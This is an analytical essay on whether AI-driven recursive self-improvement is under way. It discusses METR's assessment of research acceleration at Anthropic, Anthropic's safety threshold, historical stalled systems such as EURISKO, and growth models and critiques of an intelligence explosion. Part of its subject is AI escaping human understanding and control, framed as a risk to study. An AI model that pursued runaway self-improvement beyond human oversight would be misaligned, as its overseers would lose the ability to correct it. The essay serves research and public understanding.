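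A doubling in the pace of AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index had already begun to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and developers put more emphasis on reinforcement learning. Claude Code did not exist yet, and Claude's share of Anthropic's code was still tiny ten months later. The pace can evidently almost double because researchers find a better way to train models.

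Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that if AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing to train them and because researchers find better methods. If the growth in computing stays the same, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If each source used to contribute half, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total.
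2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and also computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, results grow with the square root of labour. Tripling the results with the same computing then takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to keep going at the new pace.

Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of about 4 to 9 at the start, and perhaps 10 by October. That is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but neither number strongly supports the other, because Cotra's estimate depends on a very simple model and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and framing, and earlier research on how hard it is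 to get accurate answers to such questions.

Conversely, if researchers really were working ten times faster and the models were improving only twice as fast, then most of the extra work went into overcoming other limits. Similarly, a large reduction in search in PRODIGY and Soar produced a much smaller gain in speed, or none.

### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can't check most of this. Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR the redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

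METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but the public has only a redacted summary. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the conclusions harder to check.

Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

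An outside group saw the evidence and reached its own judgment, whereas readers had only Lenat's word for what EURISKO did. But readers still can't redo the group's analysis or find out why it settled on 80%. The estimate of 1.9 for the index has a published method and range, but the attribution to AI, which matters more for recursive self-improvement, depends much more on trust.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

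Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI automation must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to more computing or other inputs.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. It was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's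 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, in an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

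This can be consistent with METR's estimate, because the two comparisons use different baselines. METR compared current progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate had been, say, 20 points a year instead of 15, then 29 points would be only a 1.45-fold acceleration. The policy also covers overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers.

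The filing is therefore mainly evidence of what Anthropic expects. The company also had reasons to overstate or understate the pace of progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that it planned to sell shares later that month, when fast progress would appeal to investors, and that its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down.

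### Can the models do research on their own?

OpenAI's internal self-improvement score rose from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That 16-point rise is large, but the score measures what a model can do, not how quickly the company is progressing. A model could score much higher while the next one still took just as long to train, if people were slow to choose experiments or had to wait for computing power.

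The "shadow evaluations" of August 2026 came closer to real research. Evaluators gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, so the model could not recall the answers. Graders rejected both of its results.

Writing a paper demands more than most benchmarks do because nobody has specified in advance which experiments would answer the question or how much evidence is enough. The rejections suggest that Claude Opus 4.8 could not yet do this reliably without help. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have been harsher because they knew the author was an AI system. Human papers are often rejected too. A fairer test would mix the model's papers with human papers on the same questions and hide who wrote which.

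Anthropic already had stronger models when METR did its assessment, but METR still found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers described "signs of life", or early indications that such contributions might come soon. At the time, AI mostly helped with research that people directed.

### Acceleration and recursion

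The evidence for acceleration is fairly good. Anthropic's models have very probably been improving faster on well-specified tasks since October 2025, though the speedup could be much smaller or larger than a doubling.

If METR's attribution to AI is even roughly right, Anthropic's progress has also begun to be recursive, because its models are helping it improve their successors faster. The most direct test would apply the comparison used for hyperagents and AIDE² to people. Some teams would work with last year's model and others with the newest one, and the company would compare their results. METR had to estimate the outcome from records and interviews.

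Even a positive result would not show that the loop can speed itself up indefinitely. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he thinks the evidence for the first stage is now much stronger than before. He learned less about the second stage. A doubling without an obvious shortage of computing is evidence against the view that computing limits everything, but a shortage could still appear later. He also counts part of the speed-up as evidence about the third stage, because new training methods such as reinforcement learning made progress easier for a given effort.

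Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR expected no obvious bottleneck to stop further acceleration over the next year. That would be strong evidence for a lasting self-improvement loop, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis behind METR's expectation.

The index can't settle the matter yet either. In METR's main figures, it rises 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. We would expect a single change like this if AI had given the company a large, one-time boost, but it might also be the first year of a self-accelerating process. If the process is self-accelerating, the rate should keep rising as the models improve, even when the company's computing and staff grow no faster than before. One year of data is too short to show whether the rate will keep rising, and extrapolations from it to superintelligence assume that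 it will.

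## What past failures can and cannot show about future self-improvement

In 2007, when nearly all the self-improving systems on record had stalled, Hall considered and rejected the inference that the next one would stall too. The inference seems reasonable because most such systems since the 1950s have stalled, whereas Anthropic's acceleration is about a year old.

### Hall's arguments on both sides

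Hall asked whether there is a level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. He called this "universality", after the universal computer, which can run any program that another computer can. He expected ordinary hardware progress to make the first human-level AI 1,000 times as fast within ten years, but speed alone would not provide universality, because a faster mind may only reach the same limit sooner.

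The failed programs were one argument against universality. Another was that every known mind, animal or human, seems to have a limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee. People learn fastest in childhood, in phases that end, and nobody's intelligence has ever shown runaway growth.

Hall answered with cases in which similar reasoning would have failed. Living cells reproduce themselves, but an engineer who knew only factories might think self-reproduction impossible, because no factory can build a complete copy of itself. Evolution searches for improvements and builds on what it finds, as AM did. If AM were a reliable guide, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life.

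Hall was most convinced by an argument about the scientific community. An individual scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may cling to a wrong idea, but the community outlives its members and replaces its ideas, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it could learn. If a machine could match a human scientist, many such machines could form a scientific community, so unlimited learning would require nothing beyond human ability. He concluded that universality is possible and that past failures came from brains and programs below the necessary level. He also expected any takeoff to be slower than many people imagined, because machines would first have to reach the level of research scientists and work together.

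Science shows that learning can continue for centuries without an obvious ceiling, but science has had a growing supply of people and money. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites an economic study of computer chips, whose capacity doubled about every two years for decades. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on it. A community of machines might supply its own extra researchers, because more efficient AI lets the same computers run more copies, but we can't tell from Hall's example whether that supply would grow fast enough.

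### The forecast about programmers

Hall also made a forecast we can now at least partly check. He wrote that "early human-level AIs will be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", and said any reasonable extrapolation led to this conclusion. Getting computers to write programs had been a strong branch of AI for 25 years and had then largely disappeared.

Hall expected programming to be automated late, but it was one of the first skilled jobs that AI largely took over. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These systems still fail at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers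 can complete, so one could defend the forecast by saying that they are not yet human-level, but programming still came earlier than Hall expected.

His paper includes a good explanation of why the extrapolation failed. Lou Steinberg had told him that a program can't understand a short description of what someone wants without wide knowledge of the real world. Every attempt at automatic programming faced this obstacle, and language models largely removed it by learning from text. A long run of failures can end abruptly if they all have the same cause and that cause is removed.

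### How much twelve failures prove

If every well-built self-improvement loop had a 20% chance of continuing to improve, and people built twelve of them independently, the chance that all twelve would stall would be 0.8¹², or about 7%. Twelve stalls are therefore fairly strong evidence that the chance of success is below 20%.

They don't tell us why it is hard. Perhaps lasting self-improvement is impossible, or perhaps it is possible only above some level of ability that none of the twelve systems reached. Both explanations lead us to expect twelve stalls. If we start by giving all three possibilities equal weight, Bayes' rule changes the weights as follows:

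| Possibility | Chance of twelve stalls | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any well-built loop has a 20% chance | 7% | 33% | 3% |
| Lasting self-improvement is impossible | 100% | 33% | 48% |
| It is possible only above a level none of them reached | 100% | 33% | 48% |

A hundred more stalls below that level would leave the last two rows equal. Only a system with greater ability could separate them.

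The calculation also assumes that the twelve failures were independent, but the real failures were not. Lenat built AM, EURISKO and Cyc, and he started each later project from his explanation of why the previous one had stopped. Builders in the same decade had similar computers and read the same papers. If the twelve failures count as only three independent ones, the chance of seeing them under the 20% assumption rises to 51%, and that assumption keeps a weight of about 20%.

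Supporters of the threshold idea can raise the threshold after every failure, so the idea is testable only if they use it to predict which systems will do better. The STOP experiment offers some support for the idea, because the same loop improved over successive rounds with GPT-4 and got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. This suggests that a system needs a certain level of ability to start improving, but it doesn't show that any level is enough to keep improving.

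### Yudkowsky and Hanson on EURISKO

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in blog posts whether an AI could rapidly improve itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). EURISKO was one of their examples. Yudkowsky thought it had stalled because its improvements to itself did not lead to enough further improvements. This didn't surprise him, since the program had started far below human level and changed itself by simple rules, not as a skilled programmer would. Hanson preferred Lenat's lesson that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and that knowledge matters more than clever design.

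Later events partly supported both of them. Language models needed an enormous amount of knowledge before they could usefully rewrite programs, which fits Hanson's view. But they acquired it through a general method of learning from text, while Cyc, the project Hanson favoured, never reached the point of learning mostly on its own.

Hanson's broader case rested on the example of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson pointed out that the tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He thought that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders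 and users.

Yudkowsky replied that the important difference was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work or changes its own structure. A better mouse saved Engelbart's engineers some time but left their minds unchanged, whereas an AI that improves AI research changes the researcher. Today's AI companies have both the large communities Hanson emphasized and the fast loops Yudkowsky emphasized, so even a clear success at one of them might not settle the argument.

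### The gain ratio

The gain ratio, each round's gain divided by the one before, lets us put Yudkowsky's explanation of EURISKO's stall in numbers. If the ratio stays constant and below one, then:

total gain = first gain / (1 − gain ratio)

If the first gain is 10 points and the ratio of each gain to the one before is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. A ratio of 0.9 raises that limit to 100, and 0.99 raises it to 1,000. If the ratio is one or more, the total has no limit.

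The total depends so heavily on the ratio that we can learn little about it from a few rounds of data. The self-rewarding language model described earlier gained 5.44 points in one round and 5.06 in the next, a ratio of 0.93. If that ratio held, the gains would total about 78 points. If the second gain had been one point smaller, the total would be only about 21. If it had been one point larger, the ratio would have exceeded one, and only the test's maximum score would have limited the total.

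The ratio may also change from round to round. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), in which round *n* brings a gain proportional to 1/*n*. If the first gain is 10, the next three are 5, 3.3 and 2.5. Every gain is smaller than the last, yet the total eventually passes any number. It would take 12,367 rounds to pass 100, though, and anyone watching would have said long before then that the system had stalled. Shrinking gains therefore don't prove that a system has a ceiling, though a system without one may still improve too slowly to be useful.

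A ratio above one doesn't guarantee an explosion either, because the formula doesn't include time. If each round takes twice as long as the last and brings only 50% more improvement, progress per year slows down.

### Forethought's model of research by AI

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson included time in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI could do all the research needed to improve AI software, while the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. They begin with a simplified example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. The next doubling needs more papers, because people find the easy ideas first, and the outcome depends on how many more:

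| Doubling | AI researchers | Fizzle: papers needed | Time | Explosion: papers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the fizzle, the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles, so progress slows. In the explosion, the number of papers needed rises by half each time, so the doublings come faster and faster. Taken literally, the model reaches infinity after eight months. Nobody expects that, since physical limits would slow the process first.

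The model expresses this balance as a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is:

time ratio = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before. At 0.7, each takes about 35% longer, and at 3, each takes about 37% less time. Even at 0.7, progress could be dramatic for a while. If the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

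Eth and Davidson estimated *r* from the history of human research. Their central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, they guessed that *r* for AI software was between about 1 and 4.

The data have several weak points. The image-recognition estimate uses the number of people in the field as a measure of effort, although their average ability may have changed. It is also based on the cost of training systems, while the simplified example depends on the cost of running them. The upward adjustments are largely judgment, and two of them could each double the result.

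Most importantly, available computing power grew throughout the period. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments, which would be harder with fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their estimate to between about 0.5 and 2. This range includes both the fizzle and the explosion, since the dividing line between them is 1.

More recent estimates haven't removed the difficulty. Chan and colleagues report central values of 1.2 to 1.9 for *r* from a study of three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But they also describe an analysis in which no explosion is possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments can sometimes predict the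 results of large ones, but nobody knows how far this will continue to work.

### Ord on the length of each round

Ord argues that models like this one leave out the generation time, which is how long each round of the self-improvement loop takes. Ray Solomonoff had shown in 1985 how shrinking rounds could produce runaway improvement. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

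Some models imply that self-improvement could shoot up to infinity at a particular date, but this can happen only if the rounds of improvement can become as short as we like. If every round takes at least a week, a year contains at most 52 of them, and the total improvement remains finite however large each one is. Growth might still be faster than exponential. Ord thinks a minimum round length is very likely, because changing an agent's scaffold may take seconds but training a new model takes months.

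He makes no numerical forecast, but he finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, settle into a fast exponential once they couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off. He also warns that AI progress doesn't have to become infinite to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, a decade of progress would still fit into a year.

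Ord concludes that measurements over a limited stretch can't show whether growth will explode without strong assumptions about what follows, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the loop. This matters for the historical record too. Faster growth is some evidence for an explosion and slower growth is some evidence against one, but a process can slow down in one range and speed up in another.

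### The sceptics' arguments and the replies

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate until they were thousands of times more intelligent. He compares this with population growth, which sped up for so long that a well-known model from 1960 predicted an infinite population in 2026. Growth then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

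One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that AI researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them. He is right, but the growth models already include this problem. Their predictions depend on whether the number of AI researchers would grow faster than the difficulty of the research, which could happen even if every idea were harder to find than the last.

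Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the optimists. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the process becomes only ten times faster. For it to become a hundred times faster, the part AI can't speed up must shrink to 1%. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation could trigger an explosion despite these bottlenecks, but they acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

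Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Ord replies that this depends on the scale, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. It isn't clear which scale better represents intelligence.

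The AI researcher François Chollet is another prominent critic. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, count him among those who think fundamental constraints or diminishing returns would prevent machines from quickly passing beyond human understanding and control. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, so on his view a system can score higher on many tests without becoming more intelligent. His warning about benchmarks is fair, but a company could still speed up its research with a system that was skilled at AI research and poor at learning anything else.

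Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts that AI is already improving AI but expects much of the benefit to leak away. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, written in March 2026, he gives three causes:

- Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's prediction error, while the best researchers have to balance many measures at once.
- Extra agents add less and less, because they tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to direct them. A researcher may manage four agents well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day.
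- People will continue to decide who gets the most expensive computing resources, and those decisions involve company politics.

Lambert therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. This could still fit his view, because he predicted a big step in 2026 and the doubling may be a single step up to a faster but steady pace. His second cause is the one most likely to weaken as models improve, because they may become able to direct other agents themselves. He expects those better models to run into the same difficulty, but nobody has tested them yet.

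Thorstad's most general objection is that supporters extrapolate from a favourable moment. Chalmers, for instance, pointed to the large difference between what Turing could design and what an average person could. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The same objection applies to extrapolating from EURISKO's stall in the 1980s. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) agree with Thorstad that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption and that natural processes usually level off. They add that nobody knows when that will happen in AI research, which AI has only begun to automate.

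### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. The most common doubt was about a shortage of computing power.

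Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while those at universities more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics said that decades of broken promises had made their culture sceptical, and one said that anyone who raised the subject could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups were extrapolating from experience, which for academics was a long record of failure and for company researchers a short record of success. Both also had incentives to hold their views, since companies need to impress investors and academics need to satisfy critical reviewers.

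We can't use these numbers to estimate how likely an explosion is. The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. Some participants were invited because they had already published on the subject, and others because earlier participants or professional contacts had suggested them. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

The participants' reasons are more useful than their votes, because some participants described a threshold specific enough to test. One company researcher said models would reach a "bootstrapping level" when they could evaluate and rank their own answers, which would remove the need for human time. Models can already do this to some extent. The self-rewarding models ranked their own answers and improved for a few rounds, but without extra training for the judge, the gains had nearly stopped by the fourth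 round. So a limited ability to rank answers isn't enough, and if there is a threshold, it must require more reliable judgment or something else as well.

Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and many expected ideas to be the harder part. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many of both. Researchers could test this by having models and people each choose which experiments to run under the same computing budget, then comparing the results.
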